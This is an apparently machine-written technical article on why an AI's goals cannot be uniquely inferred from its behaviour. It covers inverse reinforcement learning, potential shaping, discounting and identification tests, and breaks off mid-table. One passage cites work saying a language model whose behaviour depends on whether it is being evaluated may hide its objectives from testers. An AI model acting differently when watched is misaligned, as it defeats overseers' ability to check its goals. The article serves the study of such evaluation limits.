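# Discrete and continuous ambiguity when inferring an AI's goals from its behaviour

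## Goals, behaviour and the two kinds of ambiguity

Inferring a goal from behaviour means working backwards from what an agent does to what it is trying to bring about. Economists do this when they estimate people's preferences from their purchases. In machine learning the task is called inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a reward, which is a numerical score for what happens. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. People who evaluate AI systems do the same, usually less formally, when they infer a model's goals from its behaviour in a test. The main difficulty is that many different goals can produce exactly the same behaviour.

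Suppose an AI system answers each customer's question by choosing between two drafts. In every recorded case, one draft is correct, the other is wrong, and the customer prefers the correct one. The system sends the correct draft 73.1% of the time. Ana concludes from the log that the system aims for accuracy, but somewhat noisily. Ben concludes that it aims for the customers' approval, with the same amount of noise. Their explanations fit every entry in the log equally well, and they would make the same forecast for tomorrow if tomorrow's questions were like today's.

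### The terms

A *goal* is whatever one models the system as pursuing, written as a reward or utility function: Ana's gives one point for a correct draft and nothing for a popular one. A *policy* is the set of probabilities with which the system takes each action in each situation, so "send the correct draft with probability 0.731" is one line of a policy. Getting from the first to the second takes a *behavioural model*, an assumed rule that turns a goal into a policy. Exact maximisation is one such rule, and it fits this system badly, since a perfect maximiser with Ana's goal would send the correct draft every time. Softmax choice is another: the probability of each option is proportional to $e$ raised to its utility. If $a$ is the weight on correctness and $b$ the weight on approval, the rule gives

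$$P(\text{correct and liked}) = \frac{e^{a+b}}{e^{a+b}+1},$$

which comes to 0.731 when $a+b=1$.

Two goals are *observationally equivalent* when they predict the same distribution of observed behaviour, as Ana's ($a=1$, $b=0$) and Ben's ($a=0$, $b=1$) do. The *equivalence class* of a goal is the set of all goals observationally equivalent to it. For the draft-sending system, this class contains every pair with $a+b=1$, including an even split and $a=3$, $b=-2$, which puts a large positive weight on accuracy and a negative weight on pleasing people.

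A quantity is *point-identified* if the distribution of the observed behaviour and the model's assumptions together determine it uniquely, as they do the sum $a+b$. It is *partially identified* if they narrow it to a set or an interval but not to one value. For example, if neither weight is negative, $a$ lies between 0 and 1. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), a survey of the many senses of "identification" in econometrics, treats point identification as the special case in which the set has one member. *Identification* (Dufour and Hsiao, 2007) gives a simple example in which an observed quantity has mean $\mu_1-\mu_2$. Observations reveal the difference, say 4, but infinitely many pairs fit it, and determining the pair requires an outside assumption. If $\mu_2=3\mu_1$, for instance, then $\mu_1=-2$ and $\mu_2=-6$.

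All of this depends on the behavioural model. The value $a+b=1$ assumes a fixed amount of noise in the system's choices. If the noise and both weights were doubled, the log would look the same. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for inferring travellers' preferences, lists this ambiguity between the scale of the reward and the scale of the noise among the standard ones.

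### Too little data, or the wrong kind

Ana and Ben might try to settle the matter by reading more of the log. The standard error of the estimated share of correct drafts is about 4.4 percentage points after 100 questions and about 0.44 after 10,000. Reading more therefore makes their estimate of $a+b$ more precise, but it doesn't improve their estimate of $a$ alone, because Ana's goal and Ben's goal fit the log equally well however many questions they read.

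The first kind of uncertainty is sampling error, which more observations reduce. The second is a failure of identification. Lewbel says identification comes logically before estimation because it concerns what one would know given unlimited data of the type at hand. If even unlimited data would not reveal a parameter's value, the parameter is unidentified and, as Dufour and Hsiao note, no method can converge on its true value as the sample grows.

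When decisions unfold over time, we can count how many degrees of freedom in the reward remain undetermined by the agent's behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), consider an agent that makes softmax-style choices in an environment with $n$ states and $k$ actions. With enough observation, the frequencies of its choices converge on its policy. But a reward for every action in every state consists of $n\times k$ numbers, and the policy supplies only $n\times(k-1)$ independent ones, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. With ten states and four actions, the policy gives thirty constraints on forty unknowns. The remaining ten degrees of freedom, one per state, stay undetermined "regardless of how rich the data is", in the words of *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026).

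In practice, the line between the two kinds of ambiguity is blurrier. Suppose accuracy and approval conflict in one question out of a thousand. The log then technically identifies $a$ and $b$ separately, but only about ten of 10,000 questions help to separate them, and the share of correct drafts among ten has a standard error of around 15 percentage points. Econometricians call this weak identification, and Dufour and Hsiao warn that being close to a failure of identification has much the same practical consequences as the failure itself. Collecting more data helps very slowly, so it is much faster to look for the rare questions deliberately.

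So the new data need to differ in kind from the old, which a tester can't always arrange. Lewbel points out that an experimenter can learn how an outcome depends on temperature only at temperatures the laboratory can reach. Language models may pose a harder version of this problem. According to *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026), the assumptions behind the usual identification results fail when a model's behaviour depends on whether it is being evaluated and testers have only finitely many interactions with it. Under those conditions, the paper adds, behaviour alone may not be enough to single out the model's objectives.

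### Shape and substance

When several goals fit the observed behaviour, two easily confused questions remain. The first is whether the members of this equivalence class are separate points or form a *continuous ambiguity*, in which one can move smoothly from one goal to another without changing the observed behaviour. The second is whether the members differ in anything one wants to know. The seriousness of the ambiguity depends on those differences rather than on the number of candidates, so a short list can be a large problem and an infinite family a small one.

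| | Members agree on what one wants to know | Members differ on it |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate points** | Swapped labels: "objective 1" and "objective 2" trade names | Maximising $R$ versus systematically minimising $-R$ |
| **Continuous family** | Adding a constant to utility: 0 and 1 become 5 and 6, or any other pair one apart | Rewards that agree in training and diverge elsewhere: every $a+b=1$ |

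Swapped labels are a *naming ambiguity*, because the alternatives differ only in which name goes with what, and a convention settles the matter. The sign-flipped agent in the next cell is a *substantive discrete ambiguity*. With the scale of $R$ held fixed, there are just two candidates, and they have opposite goals. An agent that always picks the option with the highest $R$ makes the same choices in every possible environment as an agent that always picks the option with the lowest $-R$. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) studies the general problem of inferring a reward without knowing how rational the agent is, and stresses that watching the agent in more environments doesn't resolve the ambiguity.

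A difference with no observable consequences doesn't matter for prediction. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* similarly says that one could use either of two physical theories that make identical predictions. But people often want to know an agent's goal for other purposes. Someone who wants to act on the agent's behalf, by giving it more of what it is after, would do opposite things under the two readings.

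Adding a constant to a utility function gives an infinite family of functions that all predict the same choices, because softmax probabilities depend only on differences in utility. Utilities of 6 and 5, for example, give the same probabilities as 1 and 0. However, *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* notes that adding a constant to the reward for each step is harmless only when the length of the episode is fixed or otherwise controlled. Suppose an agent can stop now for a reward of 0 or continue for two more steps at −1 each. It does better to stop. If 2 is added to the reward for every step, continuing earns +2 in total, so the agent does better to continue. Adding a constant once to the utility of each complete outcome never causes this.

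Ana and Ben are in the last cell. When the correct draft will disappoint the customer and the wrong one will please them, the system sends the correct draft with probability $e^a/(e^a+e^b)$. This is 73.1% under Ana's goal, 26.9% under Ben's, and 50% under an even split. The log is consistent with all three, and with anything in between.

Behaviour can also leave it unclear whether an AI is rewarded for an action or for its result. Suppose a robot at a junction turns left 73.1% of the time because its charging dock, worth 1 to it, is on the left. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey covering both economics and machine learning, describe a trivial estimator that sets the reward of each action to the logarithm of its observed probability. This gives −0.31 for turning left and −1.31 for turning right, which fits the robot's behaviour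 perfectly but assigns the whole difference of 1 to the turn and none to the dock. If the dock is moved to the right, the estimated reward still predicts 73.1% left turns, while the robot's actual reward predicts 26.9%. Any division of the one point between turn and dock would fit the original behaviour equally well, a simple case of what the literature calls potential shaping.

Which row a problem falls in can depend on the number of objectives in the model. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) models a human judge who compares two behaviours on several objectives and may call them incomparable. The judge's answers depend only on the sum of the advantages across objectives and on how spread out they are. With two objectives, the answers determine everything except a scale factor and which objective comes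 first. With three, they also leave an uncountable family of rotations undetermined. For example, if one behaviour beats another by 3 on the first objective and ties on the other two, the judge would answer just as if its advantages were −1, 2 and 2, because the sum and spread are the same. Yet with those advantages, the behaviour loses on the first objective and wins on the other two. The aggregate utility is the sum of the advantages, so it is the same in both cases.

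Which column of the table a problem belongs in depends on what we want to know. If Ben only wants to forecast next week's ordinary log, his dispute with Ana belongs in the harmless column. *Task-Aware Identifiability* (2026) describes identifiability as a match between the distinctions that observation preserves and those that a task requires. Similarly, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, count ambiguity as unproblematic when every compatible reward leads to the same outcome in the given application.

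### Where the problem comes from

Economists encountered this problem first. In 1915 Philip Wright noticed that an apparent upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was really a supply curve, traced out by shifts in demand. Lewbel treats this as the first recognition of the textbook identification problem. Around 1950 Tjalling Koopmans, Olav Reiersøl and Leonid Hurwicz gave formal definitions, including one of observational equivalence.

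In control theory, Kalman asked in 1964 whether one could recover the coefficients of a cost function by observing optimal policies. Stuart Russell took up the question for machine learning in a 1998 paper, which Cao and colleagues credit with observing that the problem is ill-posed, meaning that the data don't determine an answer. In the extreme case, a reward that is the same everywhere makes every action optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Two years later, Andrew Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called the existence of a large set of fitting rewards "degeneracy", and suggested choosing the reward that best separates the observed policy from other policies. This is a sensible way to get a usable answer, but it gives no reason to think that the agent has that reward rather than one of the others.

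Rawat and Rust recount that econometricians working on dynamic choice had reached similar negative results during the 1990s. For a long time, reward-learning researchers commonly responded by adding assumptions until only one answer remained. Skalse and colleagues instead set out to describe the ambiguity that each source of data leaves.

### The order of work

The first step is to find the class, which for the draft-sending system is every pair with $a+b=1$. The second is to describe its shape, in this case a line, or a line segment if negative weights are ruled out. The third is to choose a *normalisation*, a rule that picks one representative from each class. It is fair to set the utility of a wrong and unwelcome draft to zero, but not to set $b$ to zero "for convenience", because that decides the argument in Ana's favour. Rawat and Rust give a similar warning about the common practice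 of fixing the reward of one action in each state. If the fixed value is wrong, the model can fit the observed choices perfectly and still mispredict behaviour when conditions change.

After that, one keeps only the *invariant conclusions*, which hold for every goal in the class. Ana and Ben can report that the system favours drafts that are both correct and popular over drafts that are neither, and by how much, but they can't report that it is honest.

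They should look for evidence that narrows the class only now, when they know that they need questions on which the correct answer is the unwelcome one. Suppose they find 400 of these questions and the system sends the correct draft for half of them. If the same softmax rule also holds for these questions, $a$ is 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.05.

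## How to find every goal that fits the behaviour

Finding an equivalence class means fixing the form of the goal, the behavioural model and the kind of observation, then solving for every goal that predicts those observations. For Ana and Ben this took one line of algebra. The same procedure works for an agent whose actions affect the situations it meets later, such as the robot at the junction, but the algebra is longer because the agent may value the action itself or its result.

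The behavioural model is the most doubtful ingredient. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that a complete account of how human preferences turn into behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and psychology, but that most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms assume some simple kind of noisy optimality. A wrong model leads to a different class of goals, and the calculation may not reveal the error. So it helps to work through one standard model in full and then change its parts.

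### Softmax choice over time

A *Markov decision process* is the usual model of an agent acting over time. At each step the agent is in a *state* $s$, takes an *action* $a$, and receives a reward $r(s,a)$. The *transition probabilities* give the chance of each possible next state $s'$, and they depend only on $s$ and $a$. A reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

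To apply softmax here, we need a number for each action that includes its consequences. Call it $Q(s,a)$, and let $V(s)$ be the value of being in state $s$. With the temperature (the amount of noise) set to 1, three equations define the agent's behaviour:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \log\sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi(a\mid s) = e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}.$$

The first equation adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state. The second is a smoothed maximum, which with two actions exceeds the larger $Q$ by at most $\log 2$, about 0.69. The third is the softmax rule, and $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the policy. Suppose for now that the observer has an unlimited log covering every state, and so knows the policy and the transition probabilities exactly. The observer also knows $\gamma$ and the temperature, but not the reward.

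Suppose a system has two states, A and B. In each state it can stay or switch to the other, and its actions always succeed. Let $\gamma = 0.5$, and consider two candidate goals.

| | Stay in A | Switch from A | Stay in B | Switch from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward 1** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Reward 2** | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

Under Reward 1, solving the equations gives $V(A)=1.76$ and $V(B)=2.46$. At A, staying is worth half of $V(A)$, or 0.88, and switching is worth half of $V(B)$, or 1.23. The gap of 0.35 makes the system switch with probability 0.59. At B, staying is worth $1+1.23=2.23$ and switching is worth 0.88. The gap of 1.35 makes the system stay with probability 0.79.

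Under Reward 2, $V(A)$ is again 1.76, but $V(B)$ is 0.46. At A, staying is worth 0.88 and switching is worth $1+0.23=1.23$, so the gap is again 0.35. At B, staying is worth 0.23 and switching is worth $-2+0.88=-1.12$, so the gap is again 1.35. The probabilities are therefore exactly the same as before, about 0.59 and 0.79.

In ordinary terms, these are different goals. A system with Reward 1 is rewarded for being in B. A system with Reward 2 gets nothing for being there, but is rewarded for arriving and heavily penalised for leaving.

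### Why potential shaping leaves the policy unchanged

Reward 2 comes from Reward 1 by potential shaping. Pick any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and define a new reward

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')].$$

With $\Phi(A)=0$ and $\Phi(B)=-2$, the reward for switching from A rises from 0 to $0+0-0.5\times(-2)=1$. The reward for staying in B drops from 1 to $1-2+1=0$, and the reward for switching from B drops from 0 to $-2$. The reward for staying in A does not change.

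Following a single path through states $s_0, s_1, s_2$ and so on shows why this works. The first step adds $\Phi(s_0)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ to the total. The second adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$, whose first term cancels the second term of the first step. Later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only $\Phi(s_0)$. Every path from a given starting state therefore gains the same amount, so the agent has no new reason to prefer one to another.

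*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the full proof for the softmax agent, which runs as follows.

1. Guess that shaping raises the value of every action in state $s$ by $\Phi(s)$, so that $\tilde Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)+\Phi(s)$.
2. Adding the same number to every $Q$ in a state adds that number to the log-sum. Hence $\tilde V(s)=V(s)+\Phi(s)$.
3. Check the guess against the first equation. The right-hand side is
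$$\tilde r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\tilde V(s')] = r(s,a)+\Phi(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')].$$
The two terms in $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]$ cancel, leaving $Q(s,a)+\Phi(s)$, which is $\tilde Q(s,a)$.
4. The equations have no other solution. If two guesses at $V$ differ by at most $d$ in any state, substituting them into the equations gives results that differ by at most $\gamma d$, so two different solutions would have to be closer together than they are.
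5. The new policy is $e^{\tilde Q(s,a)-\tilde V(s)}$. Both terms in the exponent have gained $\Phi(s)$, so it equals $e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}$, the old policy.

The argument holds for any bounded $\Phi$. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that shaping preserves an exact maximiser's optimal policies in every environment. Some papers reverse the signs of both $\Phi$ terms in the formula, which gives the same family because $-\Phi$ is bounded whenever $\Phi$ is.

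### Why nothing else fits

The converse is what turns a recipe for examples into a description of the whole class. Suppose that rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ produce the same policy, and let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be the values they give to each state. Taking logarithms of the softmax rule, we get for each of them

$$\log\pi(a\mid s) = r_i(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_i(s')]-V_i(s).$$

The left-hand side is the same for both. Subtracting one equation from the other and writing $\Phi$ for $V_1-V_2$ gives

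$$r_1(s,a)-r_2(s,a)=\Phi(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')].$$

So any two rewards that fit differ by potential shaping. Cao and colleagues express the theorem in a form that doubles as a procedure. For any policy that gives every action some probability, and for any function $v$ of the state, exactly one reward has that policy as its softmax policy and $v$ as its value function:

$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')].$$

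We read $\log\pi$ off the log, put in every possible $v$, and have the complete class. In the two-state example the logarithms of the four probabilities are −0.88 and −0.53 for staying and switching at A, and −0.23 and −1.58 for staying and switching at B. The class is therefore

$$\begin{aligned} r(A,\text{stay})&=-0.88+0.5\,v(A), & r(A,\text{switch})&=-0.53+v(A)-0.5\,v(B),\\ r(B,\text{stay})&=-0.23+0.5\,v(B), & r(B,\text{switch})&=-1.58+v(B)-0.5\,v(A). \end{aligned}$$

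There are four unknown rewards but only two independent observations, the log-odds of 0.35 at A and 1.35 at B, so $v(A)$ and $v(B)$ can be chosen freely. Setting $v(A)$ to 1.76 and $v(B)$ to 2.46 gives Reward 1, and lowering $v(B)$ to 0.46 gives Reward 2. Setting both to zero makes the rewards equal to the log-probabilities, which is the trivial estimator that Rawat and Rust describe.

In this two-dimensional family, raising $v(A)$ and $v(B)$ by the same amount only adds a constant to all four rewards. The difference between them matters because changing it shifts reward between being in a state and getting there.

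Econometricians had found the same class by a different method. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) show that if we fix the discount factor, the distribution of the random element in choice, and the agent's present and future payoffs from one reference action, exactly one set of payoffs for the remaining actions fits the data. Different payoffs for the reference action lead to a different set that fits equally well. They prove this for two periods and say the argument extends easily to any finite number.

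Choosing the reference action's reward in each state amounts to choosing $\Phi$ in each state. If staying is the reference action, the formulas above show that we can choose $v(A)$ and $v(B)$ to give it any two rewards. Setting both rewards to zero, a common normalisation in econometrics, selects Reward 2, even if the system has Reward 1.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend this result to very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. For rewards built from a fixed list of features, they also show that the squared error of the estimate shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of recorded trajectories. But they weight the error by how sharply the fit responds to each combination of parameters, so errors in a combination that doesn't affect the fit aren't counted. As with Ana and Ben's log, more data improve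 the estimate of the family but don't help locate the true reward within it.

A more sophisticated algorithm doesn't help either. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trains a reward-like score together with a classifier that distinguishes the expert's behaviour from an imitator's. Kang shows that when this training succeeds perfectly, the score equals $\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which we could compute directly from the choice frequencies.

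### What the form of the goal contributes

All this assumes a reward of the form $r(s,a)$. If the reward depended only on the state, staying and switching would give the same immediate reward, so the agent's preference for the action leading to B would come entirely from the difference in value between the two states. The log-odds of choosing that action would then have to be equal at A and B. They are 0.35 and 1.35, so no state-only reward fits, and the observer learns that either this form or the behavioural model is wrong.

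More goals fit the behaviour if the reward can also depend on the next state, as Skalse and colleagues allow. Suppose that switching works only nine times in ten. A reward of 0 whatever happens then has the same expected value as a reward of 1 for success and −9 for failure, since $0.9\times1-0.1\times9=0$. The softmax agent responds only to the expected value, so it behaves the same way under both. Skalse and colleagues call this second source of ambiguity, in addition to potential shaping, $S'$-redistribution. It also lets the reward for impossible transitions, such as staying in B and ending up in A, take any value.

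### One model, two literatures

Econometricians found the same class, which is no coincidence. In their *dynamic discrete choice* models, used for questions such as when a bus company should replace an engine, each action in each period comes with a private shock to its payoff, which the agent sees and the observer doesn't. The agent takes the action with the highest total payoff, so it never chooses at random. In machine learning, *entropy-regularised* inverse reinforcement learning describes an agent that does choose at random, because its objective includes a bonus for the entropy, or unpredictability, of its policy.

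At A under Reward 1, switching is worth 0.35 more than staying. On the econometric account, the system switches unless the shocks favour staying by more than 0.35. They do on 41% of visits, so it switches on the other 59%. The shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve chosen because it yields exactly the softmax probabilities. On the machine-learning account, the system chooses its own probability of switching. Always switching would get no entropy bonus and be worth 1.23, while tossing a fair coin would be worth 1.75 including the bonus. The highest possible value is 1.76, which the system gets by switching 59% of the time.

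Kang proves that the two models lead to the same equations for $Q$ and $\pi$ when the shocks have mean zero and unit scale and entropy has a weight of 1. The models therefore give the same distribution over everything an observer could record. If the shocks have a different mean, the values shift by a constant and the policy doesn't change.

This lets each field use the other's theorems. It also exposes an ambiguity outside the reward function. An agent that departs from its usual choice for hidden reasons has a slightly different goal from one that likes being unpredictable, but we can't tell them apart from any log of states and actions.

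### Changing the behavioural model

The class is also this size under other models besides softmax. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that replacing the entropy term with any other smooth, strongly convex function of the policy changes the recovered reward but not the condition for identifying it. Under all these models, the agent's choice frequencies depend on how much better one action is than another.

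Even so, two models can leave the same amount of ambiguity but different sets of possible rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning often assumes a *Boltzmann-rational* agent, which also applies softmax but computes the value of each action as if it would choose perfectly from the next step on. Skalse and colleagues prove that this model leaves the reward ambiguous up to the same transformations. In our example, however, a Boltzmann-rational agent with Reward 1 or Reward 2 would switch from A 62% of the time and stay in B 82% of the time. To get 59% and 79%, it needs a different reward, such as 0.70 for staying in B, −0.30 for switching from B, and 0 for either action in A. The rewards that fit again form a plane, parallel to the earlier one. The two planes have no reward in common, so an observer who assumes the wrong noise model would rule out the true reward with certainty.

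Exact maximisation loosens things much more. Suppose that the system always switches from A and always stays in B. Under an exact maximiser's reward, B is then worth $2r(B,\text{stay})$ and A is worth $r(A,\text{switch})+r(B,\text{stay})$. The observer learns only that the other two actions are worse:

$$r(A,\text{stay})<\tfrac12\big[r(A,\text{switch})+r(B,\text{stay})\big], \qquad r(B,\text{switch})<\tfrac32\,r(B,\text{stay})-\tfrac12\,r(A,\text{switch}).$$

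These are two inequalities rather than the two equations softmax gave, so all four rewards can vary at once. If the other three are as in Reward 1, the reward for staying in A can be anything below 0.5, whereas under softmax it had to be exactly 0. The class also includes a version of Reward 1 in which the reward for staying in B is a million.

The general result of Skalse and colleagues has the same form. We can construct every reward function that fits the behaviour by assigning any value to each state, setting the rewards of the optimal actions to deliver exactly those values, and letting every other action fall short by any amount. They assume that the agent sometimes takes each of its optimal actions. Without that assumption, actions the agent never takes can tie with the ones it does, so the rewards that fit also include the constant reward, which makes every action optimal.

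A noisy agent reveals more about its goal than a perfect one, whose behaviour shows only which action is best. The noisy agent's mistakes also show how much better that action is than the others. This extra information is only as reliable as the assumption about how the mistakes arise.

### Other ways of weighing the future

The discounting so far has been exponential, with each step of delay shrinking a reward by the same factor. Behavioural scientists usually find that *hyperbolic* discounting fits people better. It gives a reward $t$ steps away a weight of $1/(1+kt)$ for some constant $k$, so the weight falls steeply at first and slowly later. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, work out how this affects the class of goals that fit the behaviour.

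Their example is a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of -1, exercising has a reward of -16, enjoying the benefits afterwards has a reward of 30, and going home at either of the first two stages has a reward of 0. With $k=1$, the full plan is worthwhile at the start, since $-1-16/2+30/3=1$. Once the agent has a membership, exercising is worth $-16+30/2=-1$, so the agent prefers to go home. A *naïve* agent doesn't foresee this and buys the membership, while a *sophisticated* agent foresees it and doesn't buy.

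For a naïve agent with softmax noise, the class still has one free number per state, but ordinary potential shaping no longer generates it. Suppose we lower the payoff of the final stage from 30 to −6. To keep the agent's choice at the gym the same, exercising must now pay 2, because $2-6/2$ is again −1. With an exponential discount factor of 0.5, no other reward would need to change. The hyperbolic agent, however, gives the later stages different relative weights at the start than at the gym. At the start, the rest of the plan is now worth $2/2-6/3=-1$ to it, less than going home after buying, so buying is worth only its immediate reward of −1. To restore its value to 1, we must also change the reward for buying from −1 to 1.

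The new goal is strange, because the agent likes buying memberships and exercising but hates the result. The naïve agent behaves exactly as before, buying 73% of the time and then exercising 27% of the time. The sophisticated agent's behaviour changes, because buying is now worthwhile even if it goes straight home. An exact maximiser with an exponential discount factor of 0.9 would exercise under the old reward and skip the gym under the new one.

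A change to one state's reward can therefore require changes several steps earlier, which is why Skalse and Abate find no simple formula for these families. In an environment where every episode ends, one can still compute the families by working backwards from the end. Skalse and Abate also prove that the problem in the gym example is typical. In nearly every such environment, if two discount rules weight the next step differently, then for any reward there is another that produces the same behaviour under one rule but different behaviour under the other.

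A deadline can shrink the class instead. Cao and colleagues study a softmax agent that acts for a fixed number of steps, with a reward that doesn't change over time and a known payoff at the end. The agent's behaviour changes as the deadline approaches because it has less future reward to consider, and this change helps separate immediate reward from what comes later. If the environment allows enough different routes, the reward is identified up to a constant. In the two-state example, two decisions are enough. At its last decision, with nothing to gain afterwards, an agent in A would switch 50% of the time under Reward 1 and 73% of the time under Reward 2. But if the reward may differ from step to step, the original ambiguity returns.

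### States nobody saw

The count of two free numbers holds only if the log covers both states. When a state is missing from the log, the observer doesn't know the system's choice probabilities there. With $n$ states, $k$ actions and $u$ states missing from the log, a softmax agent's reward has $n+u(k-1)$ free dimensions. If the observer never sees what the system does in A, for instance, the rewards that fit form a three-dimensional family instead of a plane.

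A softmax agent eventually tries every action, so a long enough log covers every state it can reach from where it starts. Skalse and colleagues show that only the rewards in unreachable states then remain completely unconstrained. An exact maximiser is harder to learn about, because it may never visit most of the states it could reach. If one starts in B and stays there forever, collecting 1 per step, its behaviour is compatible with a reward of 10 for every step in A, as long as the penalty for switching from B is more than 8. With a penalty of 9, leaving is worth $-9+0.5\times20=1$ and staying is worth 2, so the agent never goes to A even though the reward per step there is ten times as high.

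This also shows that rewards in unvisited states are partly constrained. Whatever reward the observer assigns to A, the reward for going there has to offset it, or the agent would have left.

The log may also mix records from different agents. The 59% switching rate at A might come from a single type of agent, or from equal numbers of two types, one switching 90% of the time and the other about 27%. Magnac and Thesmar find that when a population has two hidden types and each individual's record is short, almost any choice probabilities for one type fit the data, within bounds set by the averages. Each set of probabilities leads to a different pair of goals, one for each type.

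### When the discount factor is unknown

Observers rarely know how much weight an agent gives to the future. Magnac and Thesmar repeat Charles Manski's result that any agent that plans ahead behaves the same as some agent that ignores the future and has different rewards. In the two-state example, suppose that staying in A and switching from B both have a reward of 0. Each row of this table then fits the log exactly.

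| Discount factor | Reward for switching from A | Reward for staying in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | −0.28 | 0.72 |

The move to B could come from an impatient system that likes making the move, or from a patient one that dislikes it but accepts it for the sake of what follows. The sign of the inferred reward for the move therefore depends on how patient the observer assumes the system is. For each assumed level of patience, a whole plane of shaped rewards also fits the behaviour, so the family now has three dimensions. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2026) gives the general result that, with $J$ states, identification needs at least $J+1$ further restrictions, one for each state and one for the discount factor.

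Magnac and Thesmar also list the distribution of the shocks as an unknown, though it matters less in this example. The same frequencies imply that the value gap at B is 3.9 times the gap at A if the shocks are Gumbel, and 3.8 times if they are normally distributed.

Most applied work assumes a discount factor. According to Hao and colleagues, the usual choice is between 0.9 and 0.99, although studies that estimate it often find lower values. They examined the crop choices of farmers in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023. Assuming only that payoffs rise with market profitability, they narrowed the discount factor to between 0.681 and 0.848 for farmers who planted corn after corn about 40% of the time, which is below the usual range.

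## How to tell separate alternatives from a continuous family

The two-state system was small enough that we could solve for every reward that fits. We usually can't do that for a model with thirty parameters, but we can still test whether the goals that fit it form a continuous family. We start from one goal that fits and change its parameters slightly in every possible direction. If some direction leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged, that goal normally belongs to a continuous family. If every direction changes the predictions, any other goal that fits must be some distance away.

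### Local and global identification

*Globally identified* is another term for point-identified. A parameter value is *locally identified* if some neighbourhood of it contains no other observationally equivalent value. In Ana and Ben's log, the even split $a=b=0.5$ is not even locally identified, because $a=0.501$, $b=0.499$ fits equally well, and so do pairs even closer to the even split. The goal of the agent that maximises $R$ is locally but not globally identified, because the only observationally equivalent alternative, minimising $-R$, is some distance away.

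Fitting software tends to behave differently with separate alternatives than with a continuous family. Maximum likelihood estimation searches for the parameters that make the data most probable. According to *A Parameterization-Invariant DIC* (Xiao and Rabe-Hesketh, 2026), a paper on comparing statistical models, it usually settles on one of the equivalent solutions when they are isolated, but has trouble converging when the likelihood is flat in some direction. Trouble converging is therefore a useful warning of a continuous family, but smooth convergence doesn't show that the solution is unique.

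### The rank test

Rothenberg (1971), in *Identification in Parametric Models*, supplied the standard test for local identification. It uses the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the probabilities of the data are to small changes in the parameters. For parameters $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$, the entry is

$$I_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \log P}{\partial\theta_i}\,\frac{\partial \log P}{\partial\theta_j}\right],$$

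where $P$ is the probability of an observation and the average runs over all possible observations. The matrix is singular when some combination of small parameter changes has, to first order, no effect on any predicted probability. Rothenberg's theorem is that, at a regular point, the parameters are locally identified if and only if the matrix is non-singular. A point is regular if the rank of the matrix, meaning the number of independent directions that do affect the predictions, is the same everywhere nearby. The theorem also requires the probabilities to vary smoothly with the parameters.

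For Ana and Ben's log, each question contributes

$$0.197\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix has rank 1. Raising $a$ and lowering $b$ by the same amount changes nothing, so the direction $(1,-1)$ is flat. A question on which the correct answer is the unwelcome one contributes, at $a=b=0.5$,

$$0.25\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix alone also has a flat direction, $(1,1)$. The sum of the two matrices has none, so a log with both kinds of question identifies both weights.

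In practice, we can skip the information matrix and differentiate the predicted behaviour directly. Two numbers specify the behaviour of the two-state system with Reward 1: the log-odds of switching from A and the log-odds of staying in B. The table shows how fast each one changes as we raise each reward.

| | Stay in A | Switch from A | Stay in B | Switch from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Log-odds of switching from A** | −1.231 | 0.673 | 0.443 | 0.115 |
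| **Log-odds of staying in B** | −0.231 | −0.327 | 1.443 | −0.885 |

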